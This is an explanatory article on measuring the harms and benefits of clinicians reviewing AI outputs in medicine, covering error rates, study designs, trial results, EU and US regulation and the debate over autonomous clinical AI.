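# Measuring the harms of human checks on AI-assisted care

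## What a human check does and how it can cause harm

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and suggest treatments. Often a clinician must review the software's output before it affects the patient, and can accept, change or reject it. This step is a human check, and the clinician who performs it is the reviewer. A check can stop a wrong output from reaching a patient, but it can also cause harm. A reviewer may overturn a correct output, delay a treatment that was ready to start or send a patient for an unnecessary test. Reviewing also takes time away from other patients. To find out whether a given check does more good than harm, researchers have to count both the harms it causes and the errors it catches.

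Researchers in the Netherlands developed the ARGUS algorithm to rule out coronary artery disease, which affects the vessels that supply the heart muscle, in patients with chest pain. The algorithm uses data already in the patient's electronic record. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues report interviews about the tool with 11 cardiologists and 20 cardiology patients, held in 2020 and 2021. The interviews concerned a tool that these people might one day use, so the course of events below is hypothetical.

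A family doctor refers a woman with chest discomfort to a cardiology clinic, where software analyzes her record and estimates a low likelihood of disease. If nobody reviewed this output, she would go home without a scan. That decision, by AI alone, is the baseline for judging the human check. With a check, the output waits in a list until a cardiologist reads it alongside the woman's account of her pain. The cardiologist then either approves it and sends her home, or sets it aside and orders a CT scan of her heart. The scan may show disease that the software missed, or it may show healthy arteries, in which case she has had weeks of worry and a dose of radiation that she would have avoided with AI alone.

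Many of the cardiologists and patients interviewed also doubted that a low likelihood of disease would reassure people, and thought that patients might choose a scan whatever the algorithm recommended. Patients could then have a scan even when the cardiologist agreed with the software, which would defeat much of the purpose of a tool for ruling disease out.

In this example the cardiologist reviews every case before the output takes effect. A clinic could instead limit review to flagged cases, meaning those near the threshold or with missing data, and let clear results take effect without review. (Screening programmes have a related step, arbitration, in which a further human review decides whether a screened person comes back for tests.) Or the clinic could let every output take effect immediately and have the cardiologist review it afterwards, in time to recall the patient if necessary.

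What can go wrong depends on which cases a person reviews and when. Reviewing every case gives the reviewer the most chances to catch an error but also the most chances to make one, and every patient has to wait. Reviewing only flagged cases saves much of the labour, but the reviewer misses errors that aren't flagged, such as those the AI makes with high confidence. Reviewing cases after the clinic has acted removes the wait. It is of little use once a patient has swallowed the wrong drug, so it suits decisions that the clinic can reverse.

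### The four results

Whenever the check happens, the AI's output is either right or wrong before the reviewer sees it, and the decision is either right or wrong afterwards, so there are four possible results.

| | Decision after the check is right | Decision after the check is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output was wrong** | Wrong output corrected | Wrong output accepted |
| **AI output was correct** | Correct output accepted | Correct output made wrong |

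An override is a decision to reject or depart from an AI output or a computer alert. A harmful override replaces a correct output with a wrong decision (the bottom-right result), and this is the only result in which the check creates an error. When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, perhaps through automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny), the check has failed, but the patient gets the same decision she would have got from AI alone.

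Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The correction rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the introduced-error rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. When the AI is usually right, there are many more correct outputs than wrong ones, so a reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct even if their introduced-error rate is much lower than their correction rate.

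The table fits best when there are only two options. If the choice is scan or no scan, rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. With a drug dose, the reviewer may replace one wrong dose with another. That case belongs at the top right, even though "accepted" describes it poorly.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the right answer

Medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity rather than a table like that one. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or reader identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test or reader clears. The invented example below shows how these two measures relate to the table.

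Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain come to the clinic and 100 of them have coronary artery disease. The software marks 90 of those 100 as possible disease, so its sensitivity is 90 per cent. It clears 810 of the 900 people without the disease, so its specificity is also 90 per cent. A cardiologist then reviews all 1,000 outputs. They catch 6 of the 10 cases the software missed but, out of caution, send 81 of the 810 rightly cleared people for a scan. They leave the other outputs unchanged. The check raises sensitivity to 96 per cent and lowers specificity to 81 per cent (729 of 900).

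The software was wrong about 100 people, 10 with disease and 90 without, and the cardiologist corrected 6 of those errors, a correction rate of 6 per cent. The software was right about 900 people, and the cardiologist changed 81 of those decisions to wrong ones, an introduced-error rate of 9 per cent. The check therefore raised the total number of errors from 100 to 175. It may still be worthwhile, because 6 people gain a diagnosis of a disease that can kill while 81 have an unnecessary scan, and many patients would accept that trade-off. But if a study reported only sensitivity, the check would look like a clear success, because sensitivity doesn't count the unnecessary scans.

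All of these figures depend on knowing who had the disease. The reference standard is the evidence used to determine this, such as a biopsy or later follow-up. For coronary disease it could be imaging; the wider ARGUS study uses cardiac CT to examine the large vessels and stress MRI for the small ones. The standard has to cover the people the clinic sent home as well as those it scanned, or the missed cases won't be found. It also has to be independent of the reviewer. If the cardiologist's own opinion counts as the right answer, every override is correct by definition, so no study could find a harmful one.

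### Delay, added tests and workload

The other harms can occur even when the final decision is right.

Delay is the time the check adds between a usable output and the resulting action. It means some extra days of worry for the woman with the clear result, but it may change the outcome for a patient whose condition is getting worse by the hour. Delay should be measured from when the output is ready, and it should exclude any time the patient would have waited anyway, such as for a bed.

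Added tests and treatments are those that a patient would not have received under AI alone and does not benefit from. Some result from a harmful override, as the 81 scans do, and counting these as both errors and needless tests would count the same harm twice. Others occur even when the clinician agrees with the software. For example, a cardiologist may accept that disease is unlikely but order a scan to calm the patient. The people who would run the check may overlook this kind of harm. When Drogt and colleagues asked about the benefits of the tool, 6 of the 11 cardiologists mentioned efficiency and cost, and only one mentioned a lighter burden on patients. The sample is far too small to support a firm conclusion.

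Workload is the staff time that reviewing takes. At two minutes each, the 1,000 outputs in the example would take a cardiologist about 33 hours to review, and most of that time would be spent approving outputs that were already correct. This harms the patients the cardiologist would otherwise have seen, who are not included in a study of the tool.

### Alerts and AI review

Direct studies of AI review are recent, but hospitals have long used software that warns clinicians about their orders. Both kinds of software are forms of clinical decision support, which covers any software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or recommendations. Studies of alerts are indirect evidence about AI review, because in them the software checks the clinician's orders rather than the clinician checking the software's output.

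*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, includes examples of software that checks a clinician's decisions. In one, the software notifies a clinician that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. In another, it flags low potassium after a clinician prescribes digoxin. The guidance also includes examples in which the clinician checks the software's work. The software drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, or a summary for a radiology report, and the clinician is supposed to review, revise and finalise the draft.

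An override therefore has different effects in the two settings. A clinician who overrides an alert continues with a decision already made, so the patient gets the same care as without the software. At worst, the clinician has ignored good advice. Overriding an AI output, by contrast, replaces the decision that would otherwise have stood, so a reviewer can leave the patient worse off than the software would have. Alert studies cannot provide an introduced-error rate in this sense because they include no decisions by AI alone for comparison.

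Studies of computer alerts are relevant to how human review of AI output affects attention and time. Clinicians who see many alerts, especially unhelpful ones, pay less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. A reviewer who approves hundreds of good outputs may tire in much the same way, but would then let the computer's answer through rather than dismiss its warning. The closest parallel to AI review is probably the hard stop, an alert that blocks an order until the clinician changes it or obtains permission. In both cases the patient waits for a second judgement, so findings on delay should apply to AI review better than findings on error.

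The same tool can either check a physician's judgment or produce output for the physician to check. In the ARGUS interviews, 12 of the 20 patients and 8 of the 11 cardiologists saw it as a benefit that the software could clarify or verify the physician's analysis. In that use, the cardiologist decides first and the software checks her decision, much as an alert would. Any study of such a tool needs to state whether the physician made a judgment before or after seeing the software's output.

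### Why checks exist, and the legal position

The most obvious reason for a check is that software makes mistakes and a clinician who has met the patient may notice them. A check also makes someone responsible for the decision. People in the ARGUS interviews expected the tool to shift responsibility and trust within the clinic, and Drogt and colleagues list when to overrule the system as an open question. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) regard structured human oversight as a way to establish trust and limit automation bias. These are good reasons to have a check, but they are not evidence that it improves decisions, and patients could trust a check that makes their care worse.

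The remaining reason for a human check is legal. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which Dennstädt and colleagues take to include most clinical AI tools. Under Article 14 of the Act, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the hospital to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

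These provisions do not specify whether the overseer of a clinical system reviews every case, flagged cases or a sample afterwards. Article 14 mentions the danger of relying too much on the output, but not the danger of overriding a correct one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance.

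None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among these products. A device counts as high-risk by this route only if it needs a third-party conformity assessment. Guides from before July, including Dennstädt and colleagues', still give the old date of August 2026.

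A system already on the market by the later date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law gives equal protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be reduced. Article 14 can be limited in this way, but Article 26, which requires the hospital to appoint competent overseers, cannot. The July regulation left medical devices directly subject to the high-risk rules. A separate Commission proposal, described in Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, would end that direct application.

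US law makes the possibility of a human check one condition of lighter regulation for decision support software. In 2016 Congress set four criteria that such software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a clinician's decision with recommendations. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA explains these criteria in its current nonbinding guidance, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

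In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, which requires that a clinician be able to review the recommendation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to do so and automation bias grows when action is urgent. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. However, a tool that uses the same data to predict an event within the next 24 hours remains a device under its oversight. A developer can meet the fourth criterion without showing that clinicians who review the recommendations make better decisions.

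## How to compare care with and without the check

Most studies of AI in medicine give the software to one group of clinicians, withhold it from another and compare the results. If the clinicians with AI do better, researchers have learned what the software adds to a clinician. They have not learned what the clinician adds to the software, which is what a hospital needs to know before it requires a human check. That takes a different comparison:

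effect of the check = outcome with AI plus review − outcome with AI alone

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the two comparisons produce very different results. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Doctors using only conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases, scored 75 per cent on average. Those who read an AI system's analysis before giving their own answers scored 85 per cent, so the AI appears to have added ten points. The AI system's own answers scored 87 per cent, so the score was two points lower with the doctors' involvement than without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

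The same subtraction works for days of waiting, unnecessary scans or minutes of staff time, and a check can reduce one of these and increase another.

The software's settings also affect the result. In the chest-pain example above, the cardiologist found more disease, but the check also led to more unnecessary scans. The clinic might have achieved something similar without the cardiologist by lowering the score at which the software flags possible disease. A researcher who compares the check with badly tuned software will credit the reviewer with an improvement that a new setting could have produced. Researchers also have to decide how the AI-only comparison should handle patients for whom the software gives no answer, since somebody has to see them.

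### Study designs

A three-arm trial is the most direct comparison. Researchers randomly assign patients to a clinician alone, AI alone, or AI plus review, and follow everyone the same way. The difference in outcomes between AI plus review and AI alone is the effect of the check, and the clinician-only arm shows whether the clinic should use the software at all. With real patients, the trial also measures waiting time, extra tests and staff time. But few hospitals will let software act alone on real patients, so researchers often have the AI answer written cases instead, as Everett and colleagues did.

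Where a wrong output could do little harm, or the clinic could reverse it in time, a hospital can omit the review for a random share of patients and can keep doing so as routine monitoring. The choice has to be random because clinicians would probably let the easy outputs through, which would make AI alone look better than it is.

In a paired study, a human still reviews every case. Researchers record the AI output before the reviewer opens the case, record the reviewer's decision afterwards, and compare both with the reference standard. The results fill in the four-result table from the previous section, so researchers can calculate the correction rate and the introduced-error rate separately. A paired study cannot show how patients would have fared under AI alone, because each patient's care follows the reviewed decision.

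In a paired study, the "before" answer has to be the AI's. In one arm of their trial, Everett and colleagues had doctors answer first, then read the AI's analysis, after which they could revise. The doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. The AI's advice made the doctor's answer worse in those 12 cases, but they are not harmful overrides, because the doctor started from her own answer rather than the AI's.

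To measure how the AI performs alone, researchers also have to store its answer before the clinician can influence it. In 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first. This rose to 48 per cent when the doctor went first and pasted her answers into the system, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to ignore her input.

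In silent running, the software produces an output for every patient, but the people giving care don't see it. This lets researchers check the software's accuracy on ordinary patients at no risk to them. But clinicians can't override an output they never see, so silent running supplies only the AI-alone half of the comparison. Researchers still have to find out what reviewers do with the output.

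### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose software advises doctors on which patients with a chest infection need antibiotics, and the right decision is to withhold them from anyone who would recover without them. If a doctor withholds antibiotics, the patient's recovery or decline shows whether that was right. If the doctor prescribes them and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered without them. The decision determines which outcomes researchers can see, a difficulty statisticians call the selective labels problem.

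Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, offer a way round it. They call a decision a false negative if it withholds treatment from someone who will do badly without it, and a false positive if it treats someone who would have been fine. They then score a way of making decisions by its classification risk:

risk = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

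Here ℓ is the harm of one false positive relative to one false negative. If an unnecessary course of antibiotics is a fifth as bad as a missed infection, ℓ is 0.2. Researchers cannot measure this risk for any single group because they cannot count the false positives, but with random assignment they can measure the *difference* in risk between two groups. The invented figures below illustrate this for a human check.

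| Per 1,000 patients | AI alone | AI plus review |
|---|---|---|
| No antibiotics, recovered | 650 | 625 |
| No antibiotics, got worse | 50 | 35 |
| Given antibiotics | 300 | 340 |

The check prevents 15 false negatives, since 35 untreated patients got worse instead of 50. Because patients were assigned at random, about the same number in each group would have recovered without antibiotics. AI alone left 650 such patients untreated and the reviewers left 625, so the reviewers must have prescribed unnecessary antibiotics to 25 more people. If both kinds of error count equally, the check does more harm than good, with 10 more errors per 1,000 patients. If ℓ is 0.2, the 25 extra prescriptions count as much as 5 missed infections, so the check does more good than harm. At ℓ = 0.6, the harm and benefit of the check are equal.

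Ben-Michael and colleagues' design randomly varies whether a human decision-maker sees the AI recommendation, which gives a point estimate of the difference between humans with AI and humans without it. The design has no AI-alone group, so it gives only upper and lower limits for comparisons with AI alone unless researchers add such a group.

The antibiotic example shows why. Suppose researchers have only the reviewed group and the stored AI outputs. The reviewers withheld antibiotics from 20 patients whom the AI would have treated. Fifteen of them recovered and 5 got worse, so the reviewers corrected 15 errors and introduced 5. The reviewers also prescribed antibiotics to 60 patients whom the AI would have left untreated, and follow-up cannot show which of them needed the drugs. The overall effect of the check could therefore be anywhere from 70 errors removed, if all 60 needed antibiotics,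 to 50 errors added, if none did. The true figure in this example is 10 errors added, but data from the reviewed group alone cannot narrow the range.

The range narrows when reviewers and software seldom disagree. It can also narrow when researchers have a randomised group of clinicians who never saw the output, because some of those clinicians will withhold treatment from the kind of patient whom reviewers treated. Adding an AI-alone group gives the net figure, but not how many errors reviewers introduced and how many they corrected. A net increase of 10 errors might mean 10 introduced and none corrected, or 45 introduced and 35 corrected. To tell these apart, researchers need a reference standard for each case.

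Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the method on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to require cash bail in 1,891 first-arrest cases and saw a computer's recommendation in a random half of them. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Always following the computer would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with or without the recommendation. In that court, human review of the software probably did some good, although the researchers used interim data and offered the results as an illustration.

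The method relies on assumptions that can easily fail in a clinic. One is that showing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. This assumption fails when a check delays treatment, because a patient may get worse while waiting for a correct decision. The method would therefore miss one of the main harms of a check unless researchers measured delay separately.

Another assumption is that earlier cases do not influence how the decision-maker handles the next one. This does not hold when reviewers learn how the software tends to perform or tire of approving its outputs. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends effects to measure and experimental designs for studying people who use an algorithm repeatedly.

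The method also judges a decision only by what would have happened without treatment. If a patient would have got worse with or without antibiotics, prescribing them counts as correct.

### Reference standards and artificial cases

A reviewer can influence the reference standard even when her opinion is not part of it. If she clears a mammogram that the AI marked as suspicious, the patient has no biopsy. A study that relies on biopsies to find cancers will then record the reviewer's decision as correct even if the patient has cancer. Researchers can reduce this bias by following up everyone for long enough, or by giving the same definitive test to a random sample of patients on whom the AI and reviewer disagreed. Where experts judge the answers, they should not know who or what produced them. Everett and colleagues hid the source of each answer from their scorers, but the scorers had a fixed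 right answer only for the final diagnosis and used their own judgement for the rest.

Written cases, or vignettes, cause other problems. Somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and selected the facts, so the software never has to cope with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. This can make the AI look better than it would in practice, and it can deny the reviewer her best chance to help, which is to notice something the record left out. Vignettes also make the check look better than it would in practice, because no patient is waiting and nobody pays for the extra tests that a cautious doctor suggests. Everett and colleagues did time their doctors, who took about ten and a half minutes per case when the AI went first, but that figure measures only the doctors' work. A patient might wait much longer than that for the review to start.

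Researchers often use a set of cases with more disease than occurs naturally, because a study with a natural mix would need thousands of patients to include a few dozen cancers. This enrichment changes the balance between errors caught and errors introduced. A reviewer who detects extra cancers but sends some healthy women for tests will look much better in a set where one case in five is cancer than in ordinary screening, where fewer than one in a hundred is. Researchers can correct for the proportions afterwards, but changes in the reviewer's behaviour are harder to correct for, since people who keep finding cancer may look harder for it.

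### An AI first reader in breast screening

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used an enriched set of this kind, with mammograms from 220 women and 95 cancers. A first reader, randomly assigned to be either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas. One of four other radiologists then confirmed, dismissed or added marks and made the final decision, with no arbitration. The researchers separately randomised whether this second reader knew if the first was AI or human. They counted each breast separately, giving 1,760 double readings.

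They began with what they call the total effect, the change in final decisions when AI replaces a human first reader. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.8 per cent, and the odds of a correct final decision were about a quarter lower (an odds ratio of 0.75). Most of the decline came from the first reading. The researchers had set the AI to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, and at that setting its specificity was 71.5 per cent, against 84.5 per cent for the radiologists, so the second readers had many more false alarms to deal with.

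The total effect combines the AI's accuracy with the second reader's response to it. To isolate the response, Sossavi and colleagues estimated a "controlled direct effect", which compares second readers who received equally correct or equally incorrect first readings. On this measure, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high when the first reader was AI, mainly because second readers were good at dismissing the AI's false alarms. Second readers therefore corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues, but their final decisions still contained more errors because the AI's first readings were wrong more often.

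The controlled direct effect is less certain than the total effect, because the AI and the radiologists may have made different kinds of mistakes even though random assignment gave them similar mammograms. Second readers corrected 63 per cent of the benign large calcifications that the AI wrongly marked, but only 21 per cent of the benign masses. If the AI's mistakes were easier to spot than a radiologist's, the same result could appear even if second readers treated both equally critically. The separate random draw gives better evidence about the second readers' attitude. They made more correct decisions when they knew who or what the first reader was.

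A second radiologist reviewed every case in both groups, so neither effect is the effect of the check. The study's figures do allow a rough estimate of that effect. The AI alone classified 74.0 per cent of breasts correctly, and review raised that to 80.8 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 80.8 per cent as the AI's own accuracy, which would imply that the second reader did not improve accuracy.) Specificity rose from 71.5 to 79.5 per cent. Sensitivity rose only from 83.6 to 85.2 per cent, well within the margin of error, partly because second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

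The researchers used a cancer rate of 0.6 per cent to approximate ordinary screening. At that rate, those figures imply about 800 fewer recalls and roughly one extra cancer found per 10,000 screens. Nearly all the benefit of this check would come from sparing healthy women further tests.

Sossavi and colleagues argue that enriching the sample with cancers does not undermine their comparison of AI and human first readers, because the second readers saw the same mix of cases in both groups. This defence does not apply to the estimate for the check. An unusually high number of cancers may make a radiologist more vigilant but does not affect the software, so it can exaggerate the radiologist's contribution. On the other hand, the second readers did not have the earlier mammograms that radiologists normally use for comparison and that probably help them clear healthy women.

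### Results for AI alone and for teams

Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to their own 2024 trial, in which doctors with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored little better than doctors with conventional resources and far worse than GPT-4 alone. The two trials used the same vignettes and scoring scheme. The table compares them with the breast-screening study, with scores in per cent and differences in percentage points.

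| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Added by the AI | Added by the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 GPT-4 trial (medians) | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 87 | 85 | +10 | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75 | 87 | 82 | +7 | −5 |
| Sossavi and colleagues | 84.5 | 74.0 | 80.8 | −3.7 | +6.8 |

The last two columns can point in opposite directions. In the newer diagnosis trial the AI helped the doctors, while the doctors added nothing measurable to the AI. In the breast-screening study the radiologists improved on the AI, yet the combination did worse than radiologists reading alone. (The radiologists who read alone were not the ones who reviewed the AI, so that difference is only approximate.)

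The trial behind the most striking figure in the table, the 16-point loss in 2024, did not test a human check in the strict sense. Doctors could question a chatbot as they liked, so those who asked it a narrow question or ignored it never saw the full answer for which GPT-4 scored 92 per cent. One explanation proposed at the time for the loss was that the doctors lacked experience in writing prompts.

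The newer trial removed that obstacle by instructing GPT-4 to analyse the whole case, list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. GPT-4 alone performed about as well as before, but the doctors using it came much closer to its score. Everett and colleagues credit the redesign. They may be right, but nobody randomised doctors between the old system and the new one. The second group also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with about a third in the 2024 trial.

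The newer trial also did not establish that doctors with AI are as good as AI alone. It only found no statistically significant difference between them. The AI-alone score came from just 30 answers, five for each of six vignettes, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect gaps of about ten points between its two AI workflows, so it could have missed a true loss of several points. The scoring may also have understated the AI's performance, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the scorers counted the first three.

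*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. This fits the table above, in which radiologists who were more accurate than their software improved its results and doctors who were less accurate than GPT-4 did not.

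Most of those experiments may have underestimated what reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same research, found that most studies never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave feedback, and the AI's explanations were associated with better team results only when people also received feedback. This pattern is tentative because the studies differed in other ways and few tested feedback directly. It still matters for clinics, because a reviewer who clears a patient may never learn what happened to her.

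Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that the teams did not outperform medical AI alone. A hospital could cite the seven-point gain as a reason to buy the software, but not as a reason to require that a clinician review the output.

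### The argument for leaving doctors out

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla used these findings to predict how doctors' checks will affect AI's performance. According to Medical Economics, they argue that AI already outperforms doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they write, a doctor who stays involved to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

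One argument that supervision would fail is that people, especially experts, often reject advice from an algorithm even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Another is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

Much of the evidence in the essay compares AI with doctors working without it. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of those cases. Such results help show whether AI is better than doctors, but they can't show that a doctor reviewing o3's list would have made it worse, because no doctor reviewed it.

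The claim that human checks harm patients is based on Vaccaro and colleagues, the 52-study review and the 2024 GPT-4 trial, but only part of this evidence shows harm. The 52-study review found that human-AI teams were no better than AI alone, but not that they were worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors scored slightly below the AI, by a margin that chance could explain. If the check makes no difference to accuracy, it takes about ten minutes of a doctor's time per case without benefiting the patient. A hospital might well drop it to save that time, but doing so would not protect patients from their doctors' mistakes.

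The authors are also inconsistent about old evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they dismiss an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are at least as old, ending in June 2023. The authors could reasonably reply that a person's tendency to overrule good advice does not depend on the model's age. But newer software may present its advice differently, and the contrast between the two GPT-4 trials suggests that presentation matters. The authors make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI still work best together, and the breast-screening results support them.

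Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence on real patients is a study by Zeltzer of 461 patient visits. They cite it in a reply to the physician Robert Wachter, who had argued that AI does well on "curated" facts but that patients often don't know which facts matter. Wachter (2026) published the reply as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. In the study, the AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made her own. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This design comes close to a paired study of a human check, although some doctors may not have read the AI's recommendation.

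Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The visits were online urgent care for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. In 21 per cent of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, so a clinic using AI alone would still have needed a doctor for those patients. The experts who judged the recommendations were not blinded. The study gives good reason to suspect that review makes some routine decisions worse, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often that would happen elsewhere.

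The main US medical associations reject the essay's conclusion. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making and not replace it. These are positions on what a doctor's role ought to be, and neither gives an estimate of how patients fare with and without review. Whyte's question is about what patients would prefer, which is separate from which option is more accurate.

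According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also pointed out that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the authors' thesis. This weakens the case for removing doctors, but it doesn't show that their review helps. The evidence for review comes largely from the same kinds of study.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji doubts that success on separate clinical tasks will translate into better health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI advice improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested giving clinicians AI advice, so it does not measure the effect of a human check. But the same concern applies to checks, because a reviewer who improves the wording or completeness of a plan may not change what happens to the patient.

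Two of the essay's authors would profit if hospitals accepted its argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The AMA has an opposing interest because it represents the doctors whose work is in question. These interests don't settle who is right. The physician Prasad, commenting on the essay, called it "absolutely possible" that doctors with AI will do worse than AI alone. But the conflicts of interest are a reason to want trials with an AI-alone arm, run by researchers who have no stake in the result.

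One argument for the check does not depend on the results of such trials. In an October 2026 article described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because software cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. A hospital that keeps a check for this reason can still use the comparison with AI alone to measure how much error and delay the check adds for its patients.

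## Correct AI decisions that reviewers make wrong

Whether a check adds errors or removes them depends on the reviewer, and also on how often the AI is wrong to begin with. Let *a* be the AI error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong), *c* the correction rate and *i* the introduced-error rate. Wrong outputs make up a share *a* of all cases. The reviewer fixes a share *c* of them, which leaves *a*(1 − *c*) still wrong. Correct outputs make up the other 1 − *a*, and the reviewer makes a share *i* of those wrong. Adding the two gives:

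error rate after review = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)i

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (*c* = 50 per cent) and makes one in fifty of its correct outputs wrong (*i* = 2 per cent). If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, it produces 100 wrong outputs for 1,000 patients. The reviewer corrects 50 of these but makes 18 of the 900 correct outputs wrong. That leaves 68 errors, so the error rate falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent.

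A better AI might be wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, or 20 per 1,000 patients. The same reviewer would correct 10 of these errors but make 2 per cent of the 980 correct outputs wrong, adding 19.6 errors. The check would now raise the error rate from 2 to 2.96 per cent, an increase of almost half, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

### The break-even point

The check makes no difference to the number of errors when the reviewer introduces exactly as many as she corrects, which means that *ac* = (1 − *a*)*i*. Solving for *a* gives the break-even AI error rate:

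break-even AI error rate = i / (c + i)

For the reviewer above, this is 2 / 52, or about 3.8 per cent. Review reduces errors if the AI is wrong more often than that and increases them if the AI is wrong less often. For review to break even, a reviewer's correction rate has to be 9 times her introduced-error rate if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and 49 times if it is right 98 per cent of the time.

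The formula can mislead because it counts every error as equally bad. It puts the break-even point for the cardiologist in the earlier chest-pain example at 60 per cent (9 / 15), although many patients would accept her extra scans to get the extra diagnoses. It is safer to calculate the results for missed disease and false alarms separately before combining them.

Improving the AI may also change *c* and *i*. A new version may eliminate the mistakes that clinicians spot easily and leave the ones that they also miss. If the correction rate then drops from 50 to 20 per cent, the break-even point rises from 3.8 to 9.1 per cent. The reviewer will also see fewer errors, which gives her less practice at finding them and less reason to look.

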